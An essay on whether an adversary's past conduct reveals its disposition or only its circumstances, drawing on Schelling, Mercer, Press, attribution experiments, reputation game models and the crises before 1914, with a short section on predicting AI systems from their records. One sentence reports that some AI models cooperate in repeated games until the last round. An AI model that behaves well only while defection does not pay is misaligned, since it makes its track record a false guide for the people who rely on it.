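# Whether an adversary's past conduct reveals its disposition or only its circumstances

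## The question and the two answers to it

Governments try to predict what other governments will do from how they have behaved, but almost any act can be explained by either a state's disposition or its circumstances. If a state acted out of disposition, it will probably act that way again, but if it was responding to its circumstances, it may act quite differently once they change. Since the Cold War, political scientists have argued over which explanation leaders choose, and over whether leaders pay much attention to a rival's past at all. Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press gave answers that contradicted what most policymakers believed, and a lot of later research tests those answers. A similar problem has since come up with AI systems, whose developers and users want to know whether a record of good behavior predicts future behavior.

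People have read the end of the Cuban missile crisis both ways. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would dismantle the missiles. *Views on Khrushchev's Compromise with the United States on Cuba* (1962), a cable the Chinese Embassy in Moscow sent home on October 31, says that Khrushchev gave way out of fear of war and that his retreat exposed the weakness of the "revisionists", a term of abuse for communists considered too soft on the West. The diplomats expected Kennedy to ask for more next time.

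Rusk, McNamara and colleagues (1982), six of Kennedy's senior officials, attributed Khrushchev's retreat to American conventional superiority around Cuba in *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The United States had ships that could enforce the blockade at once, and enough ground and air forces to invade. They thought the American lead in nuclear weapons had not been critical. They also wrote that on October 27 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be removed once the crisis was over. The Chinese cable does not mention this assurance, and describes Khrushchev as having settled for empty words. Anyone who did not know about the assurance would think the retreat more timid than it was. The Americans kept it secret because they worried that the public would see it as a concession made out of fear.

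Both accounts come from interested parties. Beijing was quarreling with Moscow at the time, and the six officials were describing their own success. The officials also praised Khrushchev's statesmanship, so even their explanation was not purely about ships.

### The terms

The Chinese diplomats explained the retreat mainly by Khrushchev's *disposition*, a lasting tendency that shapes what an actor does across different situations. The Americans explained it mainly by his *circumstances*, or situation, meaning the pressures, stakes and opportunities he faced that week. An *attribution* is an observer's explanation of an act by disposition, circumstances or both. Nobody can inspect a disposition directly, so theorists often speak of a rival's *type*, the kind of actor it is, which others have to guess. A rival might be expansionist or security-seeking, resolute or irresolute.

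*Resolve* is how willing an actor is to risk war or some other serious harm to get what it wants. *Credibility* is how likely others think the actor is to carry out a particular threat or promise. A country can have high credibility in one place and little in another. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that no one seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

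*Reputation* is what others believe about an actor's disposition because of its past conduct. In *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a survey of the research for the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, NIDS, Yuji Maeda stresses that a reputation belongs to observers rather than to the actor. It may be wrong, or may outlast the conduct that gave rise to it. A *track record*, by contrast, is the observable history of what an actor has done, before anyone interprets it. In 1962 Beijing and Washington saw much the same Soviet retreat and drew different lessons from it.

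Credibility does not have to come from reputation. The American threat to defend California, for example, is credible without any record of earlier defenses. The dispute is over how much the credibility of other threats depends on past conduct.

### Why governments fight for a reputation

Schelling gave the classic argument that much of an adversary's past conduct reveals its disposition. American threats, he wrote, are interdependent. A rival cannot see what a government would fight for, but it can watch how that government responds when tested. If the United States let the Soviet Union scare it out of Berlin after insisting that it would stay, Soviet leaders would discount the next American warning, wherever it applied. An American president therefore had a reason to hold Berlin beyond the value of the city itself.

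Schelling used an absurd example to make the idea clear. If the Americans let the Soviets take California and attacked in full force only when they reached for Texas, he joked, the Soviets could "sue for breach of promise". By giving up California, the Americans had practically told them they could have Texas too.

Interdependence can help a defender as well as trap it. If Washington knows that abandoning Pakistan would make Soviet leaders lose respect for all American commitments, it has to defend Pakistan. If the Soviets know that too, they will believe the threat. But Schelling did not think that a country could stake its reputation on everything. A solemn congressional resolution about every small territory would "cheapen the currency", as he put it. He also cared much more about America's reputation with Soviet and Chinese leaders than about what onlookers thought. And he did not think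 that a state's policy could always be inferred from its past. In May 1950, he wrote, nobody could have guessed with confidence what the United States would do about an attack on South Korea, because it depended on how things looked in Korea, who was advising the president and what else was going on in the world.

The attack came that June, and President Harry Truman sent troops for a reason very close to the one Schelling later gave. According to the Korean War Legacy Project, Truman declared that if the Americans let Korea down, the Soviets would "swallow up one piece of Asia after another". He drew this lesson from the 1930s, when, he reminded Congress on July 19, "aggression unopposed bred more aggression" (Truman Library, 1950). In a broadcast on September 1, he told Americans that a North Korean success would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere" (Truman Library,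 1950).

Truman had reasons besides reputation to fight in Korea. He spoke of the rule of law and the Koreans' right to independence, and Republicans were already blaming him for the communist victory in China. But officials in Washington took the belief seriously, and it lasted. In the NIDS survey, Maeda writes that scholars often cite the American intervention in Vietnam as a war fought to protect a reputation for resolve. Supporters of the "domino theory" held that if the United States stayed out, its promises to resist communism would lose credibility and the rest of the region would fall.

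Truman and Schelling described what they expected Soviet leaders to conclude, but none of this shows that those leaders drew the lessons Americans feared. Mercer and Press investigated which lessons leaders actually draw.

### Mercer and Press

*America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013), published on a political blog, quotes a passage in which Mercer recalls that Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake. Mercer found that leaders do worry about their reputations, but that the worries are often mistaken. In 1996 he drew on social psychology to explain why, arguing that people attribute a rival's unwelcome acts to its disposition and its welcome acts to circumstances. We dislike it when an adversary stands firm, so we decide that it is stubborn or aggressive by nature, but we like it when it backs down, so we suppose that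 it had no choice. An adversary can therefore earn a reputation for firmness but will hardly ever earn one for weakness, because the people it yields to attribute the retreat to circumstances.

States explain their allies' conduct in the opposite way. A state whose protector comes to its aid is pleased, and explains the help by the situation, such as its own economic value to the protector. If the protector stays away, the state blames the protector's character. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer tested this argument against deterrence theory in a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for.

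The two readings of Khrushchev's retreat fit this pattern rather well. The Chinese were dismayed and blamed Khrushchev himself, while the Americans were relieved and attributed the retreat to the balance of forces. But a single case proves little, and the American reading fits Press's theory just as well.

Press (2004) argues in *The Credibility of Power* that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the rival has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and that they hardly use the rival's past conduct. He contrasts this view, *current calculus theory*, with what he calls *past actions theory*, the view that credibility depends on a record of keeping commitments. His evidence is that the German leadership of the 1930s believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once the balance had shifted toward Germany.

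People often cite Mercer and Press together as critics of the idea that reputation matters, but Mercer's theory concerns how observers explain an act, while Press's concerns whether they consult past acts at all. Suppose that an adversary stood firm in a dispute five years ago and now, with a weaker army and less at stake, threatens to fight over something else. If Mercer is right, observers took the earlier firmness for a trait and will be inclined to believe the threat. If Press is right, they will doubt it because the army is weaker and the stakes are lower.

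Suppose instead that the adversary backed down five years ago but is strong today and has a great deal to lose. Mercer would expect observers to have excused the retreat, and Press would expect them to ignore it, so neither would expect it to make the new threat less credible. Evidence that retreats invite challenges from adversaries would count against both theories. To tell the theories apart, one has to look at what happens after an adversary has stood firm, or at how states judge their allies.

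### Resolve and aims

Both men study resolve, and so does most of the field. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, complained that scholars had concentrated on reputation for resolve and neglected other kinds. The neglect matters because resolve is separate from aims. Resolve is how much a state will sacrifice to get what it wants, and a state may sacrifice a great deal to keep what it already has.

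In his September broadcast, for example, Truman reported that five American divisions had gone into combat in less than eight weeks, and announced plans to raise the armed forces from about one and a half million to close to three million. He also said the United States did not want Formosa (Taiwan) or any other part of Asia, and rejected aggressive and preventive war. A suspicious reader in Moscow or Beijing could tell from the deployment that the United States would make heavy sacrifices, but not whether it would stop at restoring South Korea, and Truman had also said that he wanted Korea united.

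American forces continued toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let them occupy all of North Korea, but the warnings failed and China entered the war. This showed resolve, but Schelling, writing in the 1960s, still could not tell what the Chinese had wanted. They might have been protecting their own border, or determined to save all of communist North Korea, or too attached to military surprise to try deterrence.

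A record of firmness does not show whether a rival is expansionist. Misjudging this can be dangerous, because a show of force that would restrain an expansionist state may convince a frightened, security-seeking one that it has to arm or strike first.

### Whether observers infer, and whether they should

Whether observers infer a rival's disposition from its past conduct is a separate question from whether that conduct predicts what the rival will do. Mercer's and Press's theories both answer the first question, which is descriptive, and neither settles the second, which is predictive. Leaders may rely on a record that has almost no predictive value. If Press is right that leaders disregard the record in a crisis, they may be wise to do so, or they may be ignoring useful information.

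The answers can still affect each other. A government that believes others are watching its record has a reason to behave consistently, and if it does, its record becomes a better guide.

Most research on states addresses the descriptive question, partly because cables and minutes of meetings can show what leaders thought about a rival. To test whether those leaders were right, researchers would want many comparable cases, but nobody can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis with a stronger Soviet navy in the Caribbean. Researchers can do something like that with AI systems, by putting the same system through one situation a thousand times, then changing a single detail and repeating the exercise. Most research on AI models therefore addresses the predictive question of whether conduct in one setting helps predict conduct in another.

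That work requires care in identifying the actor. A *model* is one trained AI system with fixed weights, such as a particular release of a language model. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds to input. An *agent* is a model together with the instructions, memory and tools it acts with. One model can serve as many agents. A company might have it answer complaints in one office and negotiate with suppliers in another. If the negotiating agent is ruthless, the model may have a ruthless streak, or someone may have told it to get the lowest price by any means. Those instructions are part of the circumstances for a person asking about the model, but part of the actor for a supplier who will deal with that same agent again next month.

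A *model family* is the set of successive or differently sized models that one developer releases under one name. Each new model is a different actor with its own weights, so the shared name does not guarantee a shared disposition. The same kind of problem arises with states whenever a new leader takes office. In the NIDS survey, Maeda lists as an open question whether a reputation belongs to the state or to its leader, and thinks both kinds may well exist side by side.

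## Theory: how much a single act can show

How much an act reveals about a state or its leader depends on what other kinds of actor would have done in the same position. If almost any government would have mobilized its army under a given threat, the mobilization reveals little about the one that did, but if only an aggressive government would have, it reveals a great deal. Probability theory makes this idea exact, and so gives a standard for what an unbiased observer should conclude.

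### Adding up situation and disposition

In *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (2022), Walker, Smith and Vul imagine a museum visitor who drops money into a donation jar while a stern guide looks on. She may be generous, or the guide may have embarrassed her into it. Their model has one number for each influence. The strength of the situation, *s*, is positive if the situation encourages the act, negative if it discourages it and zero if it does neither. The strength of the disposition, *d*, works the same way. If *a* is the probability that she gives, then

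log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*, or equivalently *a* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *d*)).

The fraction *a* / (1 − *a*) is the odds of the act, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of three to one. Adding the two influences on the scale of the logarithm of the odds keeps the probability between 0 and 1. A visitor with *d* = +1 gives 73 percent of the time when nobody is watching, and one with *d* = −1 gives 27 percent. If the guide's presence raises the first visitor's probability of giving to 92 percent, the guide has a strength of about 1.5.

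The same arithmetic works for rival states. Suppose there are only two types, aggressive (*d* = +1) and restrained (*d* = −1), and that an observer begins by thinking them equally likely. The rival then does something hostile. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

P(aggressive | hostile act) = P(hostile act | aggressive) × 0.50 / [P(hostile act | aggressive) × 0.50 + P(hostile act | restrained) × 0.50].

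With no pressure either way, an aggressive state commits the act with probability 0.73 and a restrained one with probability 0.27, so the observer should raise the probability of "aggressive" from 0.50 to 0.73. Suppose instead the rival acted under strong pressure, *s* = +3, perhaps because a neighbor was massing troops on its border. An aggressive state would then commit the act with probability 0.98 and a restrained one with probability 0.88, so the act raises the probability of "aggressive" only from 0.50 to 0.53.

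| Pressure toward the hostile act | Chance that an aggressive state commits it | Chance that a restrained state commits it | Probability of "aggressive" after a hostile act | Probability of "aggressive" after restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure against (*s* = −3) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| None (*s* = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Strong pressure for (*s* = +3) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

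Restraint under strong pressure reveals much more than giving in, and lowers the probability that the state is aggressive to 0.13. About seventeen hostile acts under the same pressure would cancel out one such act of restraint. There is also a limit to what any single act can show. However strong the pressure against a hostile act, committing it cannot raise the probability above 0.88 in this example, because even an aggressive state is only moderately aggressive.

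Mistakes about the pressure compound. Suppose the rival commits three hostile acts under strong pressure that the observer does not notice. Each act should multiply the odds of "aggressive" by about 1.1, but this observer multiplies them by 2.7 each time. After three acts the observer is 95 percent sure the rival is aggressive, when the right figure is 58 percent. More evidence of the same kind will only make the observer more confident.

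Predicting a rival's next act also takes more than knowing its type. Before any evidence, the chance of a hostile act is 0.50 without pressure and 0.93 under strong pressure. One unforced hostile act raises these chances to 0.61 and 0.95. The present situation therefore affects the forecast more than the record does, much as Press would advise, but this depends on how far apart the types are. If they stood at +3 and −3, one unforced hostile act would raise the chance of another from 0.50 to 0.91. No formula can settle how much states or their situations differ.

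### The Castro essays

Psychologists were testing how people make such inferences long before anyone wrote down this model. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 Duke University students a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. Some read that the exam question had let the writer choose a side, and others that it had assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor).

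When the writer had a choice, the students took the essay as the writer's real view. On average, they rated the writer's attitude at 59.6 if the essay was pro-Castro and 17.4 if it was anti-Castro. When the writer had no choice, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9, which cut the gap in half but still left 21 points. The students' own attitudes averaged about 32, so they were not just assuming that a writer forced to defend Castro thought as they did. They also disagreed about that writer far more than about any other, because some went by the essay and others dismissed it almost entirely.

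Jones and Harris wondered whether their readers had understood that the writer had no choice, so they repeated the experiment with a speech for a college debate. Readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Even so, readers still judged debaters assigned the pro-Castro side to be more pro-Castro than those assigned the anti-Castro side, at 41.3 against 23.7. Having some readers write an assigned speech first made no consistent difference. Jones and Harris concluded that people allow for the situation, but perhaps less than "a rational analysis" would require.

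Another part of that experiment resembles restraint under pressure. Some readers saw a speech that argued both sides equally, though the team had told the debater to attack Castro. They judged this debater to be about as pro-Castro as one who had been told to defend him and did. Under the *s* + *d* model, the evenhanded speech should have been stronger evidence of a pro-Castro attitude, because its author had resisted instructions while the other debater had followed them. Jones and Harris also took this as evidence that readers gave the instructions too little weight, although the groups were small.

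Psychologists use the term *correspondence bias* for the reported tendency to infer a disposition from an act even when the situation constrained it. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross argued that this tendency comes from a mistaken theory of behavior, in which dispositions are powerful causes and situations are weak ones. He called this the *fundamental attribution error*. If he was right, foreign ministries would probably make the same mistake about other governments.

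### Is it a bias?

The students were wrong to infer anything about a writer's opinion only if every writer would have followed the instruction. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed that an essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion if the instruction was certain to produce it, but is evidence if some people would have refused. As Walker and colleagues recount, Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and asked participants how likely various people would be to write such an essay. On average the participants expected about 85 percent of writers to comply, and their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates.

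People who expected 85 percent of writers to comply do not seem to have underestimated the power of instructions. In a 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman, only about 67 percent of students agreed to write an essay supporting a controversial school policy. If that figure is any guide to Castro essays, people were overestimating the pressure on the writer, the opposite of the error Ross described. But compliance could easily differ between essays on a school policy and essays on Castro.

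Walker and colleagues extended the argument to attitudes and pressures that come in degrees. They assumed that attitudes to Castro vary widely and that an instruction would get 88 percent of neutral people to write the essay. Under these assumptions, an unbiased observer would show the same pattern as the Duke students, with a large gap between freely written essays and a smaller one between assigned essays. The gap between assigned essays would nearly disappear only if more than 98 percent of people complied. Similarly, the hostile act under pressure in the example above is still weak evidence of a hostile disposition, since 0.53 is slightly more than 0.50.

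Their best evidence against Ross comes from an experiment that reversed the Castro study. In 1982 George Quattrone told readers what a writer already thought about legalizing marijuana and asked how much pressure the experimenters had put on the writer. Readers inferred some pressure toward the essay's position even when the writer already agreed with it. People who habitually neglected situations would not do this. The *s* + *d* model predicts it, because neither a known disposition nor a known situation guarantees an act. An observer who already thinks a rival is restrained should therefore react to a hostile act partly by suspecting unreported pressures.

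This reply defends how people reason from their estimate of *s*, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Walker and colleagues chose their values for *s* and for the spread of attitudes, and they tried to match the pattern of the old results rather than the exact numbers. They accept that people may misjudge particular kinds of pressure, but they would call this an error about those situations rather than a flaw in reasoning. The distinction is of little help to a government deciding whether to arm against a rival, because the government can apply Bayes' rule correctly, as the observer who reached 0.95 in the example did, and still misjudge the rival if its estimate of *s* is wrong.

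There is some evidence that people get *s* wrong. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, also found that the Castro results could come from consistent reasoning. But he cites experiments in which participants read essays that other participants had really written under instruction. Readers' guesses about the writers' attitudes were closer to the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported. He suggests that the bias may lie in underrating the strength of the writer's particular situation. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* presents a questionnaire that measures how much a person neglects outside demands when judging others. This tendency was distinct from intelligence, so intelligent advisers may have it too.

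Diplomats have a harder job than the students did, because nobody tells them what pressures the adversary faced. For example, anyone who judged Khrushchev's retreat without knowing of the secret assurance about Turkey would underestimate *s* and attribute too much to his disposition. Mercer describes an observer who notices the pressure behind welcome acts but misses it behind unwelcome ones. Such an observer would make this mistake only when judging unwelcome acts.

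Jennings also points out that instructions are no evidence of a writer's views only if the experimenter assigns them regardless of those views. In his study of 246 people reading essays on the death penalty, those who believed that the writer had some control over the assignment inferred a stronger attitude. States have a lot of control over their circumstances. An aggressive state may end up under pressure because it provoked its neighbors. If aggressive states are twice as likely as restrained ones to get into such a position, being in it raises the probability that a state is aggressive from 0.50 to 0.67, before the state has done anything else. An observer who excuses a hostile act because the rival was cornered should also consider how the rival got into that position.

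### Rivals who know they are being watched

Unlike the donor and the essay writers, a government often tries to influence how observers will treat it later, and so does a business with competitors. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors. Each competitor can stay out or enter the market. If it enters, the monopolist can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The monopolist does better by sharing than by fighting, and best if the competitor stays out.

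The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs, it cannot scare off later entrants by fighting the first few. In the last round there is nobody left to scare, so the monopolist will share the market. The last competitor knows this and enters regardless of what happened earlier. Fighting in the second-to-last round therefore gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Selten called this result the chain-store paradox because fighting early seems the obvious strategy.

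Kreps and Wilson removed the paradox by supposing that competitors see a small chance that the monopolist is a "strong" type, which benefits from fighting. A "weak" monopolist, which loses from each fight, then has a reason to imitate the strong one, because everyone will know it is weak the first time it gives in. In one of their examples, competitors start by giving a 10 percent chance to the strong type, and an entrant gains half a unit if the monopolist shares the market but loses half a unit if it fights. If there are twenty rounds, a weak monopolist would fight any entrant in the first sixteen, and competitors, expecting this, stay out.

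If the competitors enter anyway and the monopolist fights every one, the probability that it is strong is still 10 percent after sixteen fights, because both types would have fought all sixteen. From the seventeenth round, the weak type gives in some of the time, so a fight becomes evidence of strength. The probability rises to 12.5 percent after the seventeenth fight, 25 percent after the eighteenth and 50 percent after the nineteenth. In the last round the strong type fights and the weak type does not, so an observer who has seen nineteen fights in nineteen rounds should give only even odds on a twentieth.

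In the *s* + *d* model, concern for reputation puts strong pressure on both types. While that pressure lasts, their conduct is easy to predict, but the observer learns nothing about disposition from it. Giving in even once, however, shows that an adversary is not the strong type, since the strong type never gives in. This is one reason a government might stubbornly defend a place of little value, as Schelling urged, even if its earlier stands had revealed little about its disposition.

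*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In its model, competitors think there is a small chance that the established firm follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. Without this doubt, past behavior is "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior". With even a little of it, a firm that dislikes price wars may fight early entrants, then share the market when few markets remain. The firm will accept larger losses to protect its reputation if it has many markets left to defend and cares about later profits.

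The same logic applies to a reputation for benevolence. A state that wants to attract allies or trade may keep its promises for years whether or not it is trustworthy. States seldom know which dispute will be their last, but the incentive can still disappear, for example when a leader is about to leave office or when one prize is worth more than the future benefits of a good reputation. Researchers face a similar problem with AI models, some of which cooperate in a repeated game until the last round. A long clean record is most informative when it includes a period in which bad conduct would have been advantageous.

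### When resolve changes

In these models of reputation, an actor's type never changes. But governments change, armies decline and voters get tired of wars. If there are two types and a state has a 90 percent chance of staying the same type from one dispute to the next, a state that is certainly resolute today has only a 66 percent chance of being resolute five disputes later. After ten disputes the chance is 55 percent, little better than a guess.

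Sartori's unpublished draft *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016) examines how changes in resolve affect the incentive to build a reputation. In her model, a defender faces two disputes. In each, a challenger offers it a share of something valuable, and the defender either accepts or goes to war. Only the defender knows whether it is resolute at the time, meaning it places a high value on fighting. Its resolve is more likely than not to carry over to the next dispute, but it may change.

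Suppose that the prize is worth 10, and that war is worth 2 to an irresolute defender, 8 to a resolute one and nothing to the challenger. In the last dispute the challenger can offer 2, which only an irresolute defender will accept, or 8, which either will accept. The low offer leaves the challenger with 8 if it is accepted and nothing if it is refused, while the high offer leaves it with a certain 2. The challenger should make the high offer only if it thinks the probability that the defender is resolute is above 0.75. If the defender proved its resolve by fighting in the first dispute, that probability is the chance that its resolve has lasted. The earlier war wins the defender the high offer if that chance is 0.9, but not if it is 0.6, even though the challenger still believes that the defender was resolute when it fought.

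In this model, a reputation for resolve helps only a defender that has since become irresolute, which receives 8 in the second dispute instead of 2. A defender that stays resolute gets 8 whether it accepts a generous offer or fights. A resolute state therefore builds a reputation to insure against losing its resolve later. Sartori says the exact result depends on how the model sets up the bargaining, but she expects that under many other rules too, reputations would be at least as useful to states that have weakened as to those that have not.

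The possibility that resolve will change also makes it easier for a fight to be revealing. A fight reveals resolve only if an irresolute defender would accept an offer that a resolute one would refuse. But by accepting, the irresolute defender exposes its weakness and loses the chance of a generous offer later, so the challenger has to compensate it. With an 80 percent chance that the weakness will last, and no discount for delay, the loss is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the first offer has to be 6.8 instead of 2. The more lasting the weakness, the larger the first offer has to be. Eventually the challenger would rather make an offer good enough for both types, and then nobody fights and the challenger learns nothing. Sartori concludes that reputations are most likely to form when resolve is moderately lasting.

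Meeting the same challenger again also helps, because a challenger that expects another dispute has more to gain from finding out what the defender is like. The similarity of the disputes matters too, since resolve over one issue may not carry over to another. Sartori uses the Falkland Islands as an example of a misleading reputation. Britain had given up most of its colonies, and observers assumed that it had little interest in keeping this one. When Argentina took the islands in 1982, Britain fought to get them back.

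The model gives less support to the argument for fighting in a minor place to impress an enemy in a major one. If both sides expect the next dispute to be much larger, even an irresolute state will want a reputation for resolve. If the second dispute in the example were three times as valuable, the compensation for admitting weakness would rise from 4.8 to 14.4, more than the whole prize in the first dispute. The challenger could not then offer enough to separate the types, so a war over the smaller issue would not reveal resolve. Sartori argues that, insofar as American leaders expected later crises in Europe, fighting in Korea was unlikely to earn them a reputation for resolve. If nobody expected the larger dispute when a state fought the earlier one, the state may still benefit from its reputation, provided that its resolve is likely to have carried over.

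## Mercer's argument and the crises before 1914

Mercer argues that real observers do not weigh a rival's welcome and unwelcome acts by the same standard, as an observer following Bayes' rule would. In his 1996 book, he uses this claim to predict who can get a reputation for resolve, and in whose eyes, and then tests the predictions on the diplomatic crises before the First World War.

### How a reputation forms

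Mercer argues that an actor gains a reputation only if an observer explains its act by its disposition and then uses that explanation to predict what it will do in a different situation. If an Austrian minister thinks Russia backed down because Russians are timid, he can expect them to be timid in the next dispute too. If he thinks Russia backed down because its army was in bad shape that year, Russia has not gained a reputation for timidity with him.

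In Mercer's argument, whether observers explain an act by character or by circumstances depends on whether they wanted it to happen. An observer with correspondence bias alone would treat a retreat as a sign of character just as readily as an attack, and governments would be right to fear that retreating will make them look weak. Mercer's conclusion that this fear is mistaken therefore depends on his claim about observers' wishes.

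He compares his theory with a version of deterrence theory in which, as Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, quote him, a state's behavior in the last crisis "should govern others' expectations of that state". The two theories give these predictions:

| Act | Welcome to the observer? | Explanation Mercer expects | Reputation Mercer expects | Reputation deterrence theory expects |
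|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary stands firm | No | Disposition | Resolute | Resolute |
| An adversary yields | Yes | Situation | None | Irresolute |
| An ally stands firm | Yes | Situation | None | Resolute |
| An ally yields | No | Disposition | Irresolute | Irresolute |

The two theories differ only in what they predict about adversaries that yield and allies that stand firm. A document in which a minister attributes an adversary's stubbornness or an ally's disloyalty to its character is consistent with both.

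Mercer's advice that a reputation is not worth fighting for does not follow from these predictions alone. They imply that a state that stands firm gains a reputation for resolve with its adversaries, which is what Schelling wanted. The advice makes more sense if the adversary already considers the state resolute because of an earlier stand, since later retreats will not change its mind and another war would add little. It also makes sense if firmness makes the state look aggressive as well as resolute. But a state with no record might still gain something by fighting. Political scientists have since tested statistically whether firm states face fewer challenges.

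### Explaining away half the record

The *s* + *d* model can illustrate, with made-up numbers, how far this habit could lead an observer astray, though Mercer makes no such calculation. Suppose again that a rival is either aggressive (*d* = +1) or restrained (*d* = −1), with even odds at the start. It commits five hostile acts and five conciliatory ones, all in neutral circumstances. Each hostile act multiplies the odds of "aggressive" by about 2.7, and each conciliatory act divides them by the same amount, so an unbiased observer still puts the probability that the rival is aggressive at 0.50.

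A second observer counts the hostile acts correctly but decides that the rival had no choice each time it was conciliatory, so the conciliatory acts do not change the odds. After the five hostile acts, the odds that the rival is aggressive are e⁵, or about 148 to one, and this observer is 99 percent sure that it is.

The result hardly changes if the observer accepts that conciliatory acts are evidence but imagines strong pressure (*s* = −3) behind every one. Its estimate after the same ten acts still rounds to 0.99, and the rival would need about 41 more conciliatory acts in a row to bring it back to 0.50. If a rival was conciliatory nine times and hostile once, an unbiased observer would be almost certain that it was restrained, while the observer who explains away every conciliatory act would put the chance that it was aggressive at 0.73.

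The effect of the error depends on which trait the observer is judging. If the trait is resolve, the error helps the rival, which can yield half the time and still look firm. But a rival cannot reassure an observer who is judging its aims, and two restrained states that judge each other this way could each become nearly certain that the other is aggressive.

### Morocco, Bosnia and Agadir

Mercer devotes a chapter each to the First Moroccan Crisis, the crisis over Bosnia-Herzegovina and the Agadir Crisis, which was also about Morocco. *The Way to War*, on 1914-1918-online, dates them to 1905–1906, 1908–1909 and 1911, years in which the Triple Entente of France, Russia and Britain emerged to challenge the older Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. The same few governments faced each other every time, so officials could have used the record of one crisis in the next.

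Mercer read what officials wrote about a state during and after a crisis to see how they explained its conduct and whether they expected it to act the same way again. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, quote his conclusion that "people do not consistently use past behavior to predict similar behavior in the future". Some of the best-known documents of the period show how well the four predictions hold up and where they are weak.

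In March 1905 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, landed at Tangier and declared his support for the independence of Morocco, which France was trying to bring under its control with British consent. In June the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, resigned under German pressure, and France soon agreed to an international conference. In Britain, which was on friendly terms with France, the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, told the king that France had shown weakness, could not at present be counted on, and might give in to threats at the critical moment of a negotiation. Balfour came close to explaining France's conduct by its disposition and predicting its future conduct on that basis, although "at present" left room for France to recover. His response fits Mercer's argument, but it fits deterrence theory equally well. It also did not settle British policy. A new government took office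 in December, authorized military talks with the French in January 1906 and backed France at the conference, held at Algeciras in Spain.

At Algeciras Germany was almost alone and accepted a settlement that favored France. This time an adversary had yielded, and Mercer would expect the British to attribute that to Germany's isolation and to think no less of German resolve. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, wrote a memorandum on relations with France and Germany. Classics of Strategy recounts that he compared German behavior toward Britain to that of "a professional blackmailer" and called for an end to the "spirit of accommodation". He gave Germany no credit for having yielded a year earlier.

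Crowe clearly blamed Germany's disposition, but the disposition he described does not fit Mercer's argument well. He compared Germany to a blackmailer, who is greedy but tends to go away when the victim refuses to pay. Crowe recommended "unbending determination" because he expected it to work. He thought Germany had bad aims and rather weak resolve, whereas Mercer says that adversaries hardly ever get a reputation for weak resolve.

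Not all of Crowe's colleagues agreed with him. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the senior official of the Foreign Office, wrote a reply attributing much of Germany's conduct to its circumstances as a latecomer among the great powers. He thought the British Empire must look to a foreigner like a giant sprawling over the globe with gouty fingers and toes, which nobody could approach without making it scream. Sanderson and Crowe served the same country and presumably wanted much the same things from Germany, so their wishes cannot explain why they disagreed.

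The Bosnian crisis began in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, which it had occupied for thirty years. Serbia protested and looked to Russia for help. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, whose army had not recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, gave way. This crisis offers the best kind of test of Mercer's argument because Russia's adversaries and friends observed the same retreat under the same circumstances. If its adversaries attributed the retreat to the state of its army while its friends attributed it to a lack of nerve, the difference would have to come from the observers.

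The British and French reactions are hard to classify. Arthur Nicolson, the British ambassador in St. Petersburg, was dismayed and wrote to London that Germany and Austria-Hungary were carrying out a carefully prepared policy and had wanted revenge for Algeciras. He attributed their firmness to their intentions, as Mercer predicts. But the French had told Russia in February that its vital interests were not at stake, which suggests that they did not want it to stand firm.

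German expectations of Russia in July 1914 show a weakness in Mercer's two-step definition of a reputation. As Austria-Hungary prepared to act against Serbia again, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to fight but would be in a few years. Jagow was explaining Russia's behavior by its situation, so on Mercer's definition Russia did not have a reputation for irresolution with him. He nonetheless expected Russia to stay quiet if Austria-Hungary and Germany were firm enough, much as he would have if he had thought Russians timid. A retreat can encourage a later challenge even if the challenger infers nothing about character, as long as it thinks the weakness behind the retreat is still there. About a week later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told his fellow ministers that Germany had taken Russia's earlier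 concessions for weakness. He may have been wrong about how the Germans explained those concessions and still right to worry about what they would do.

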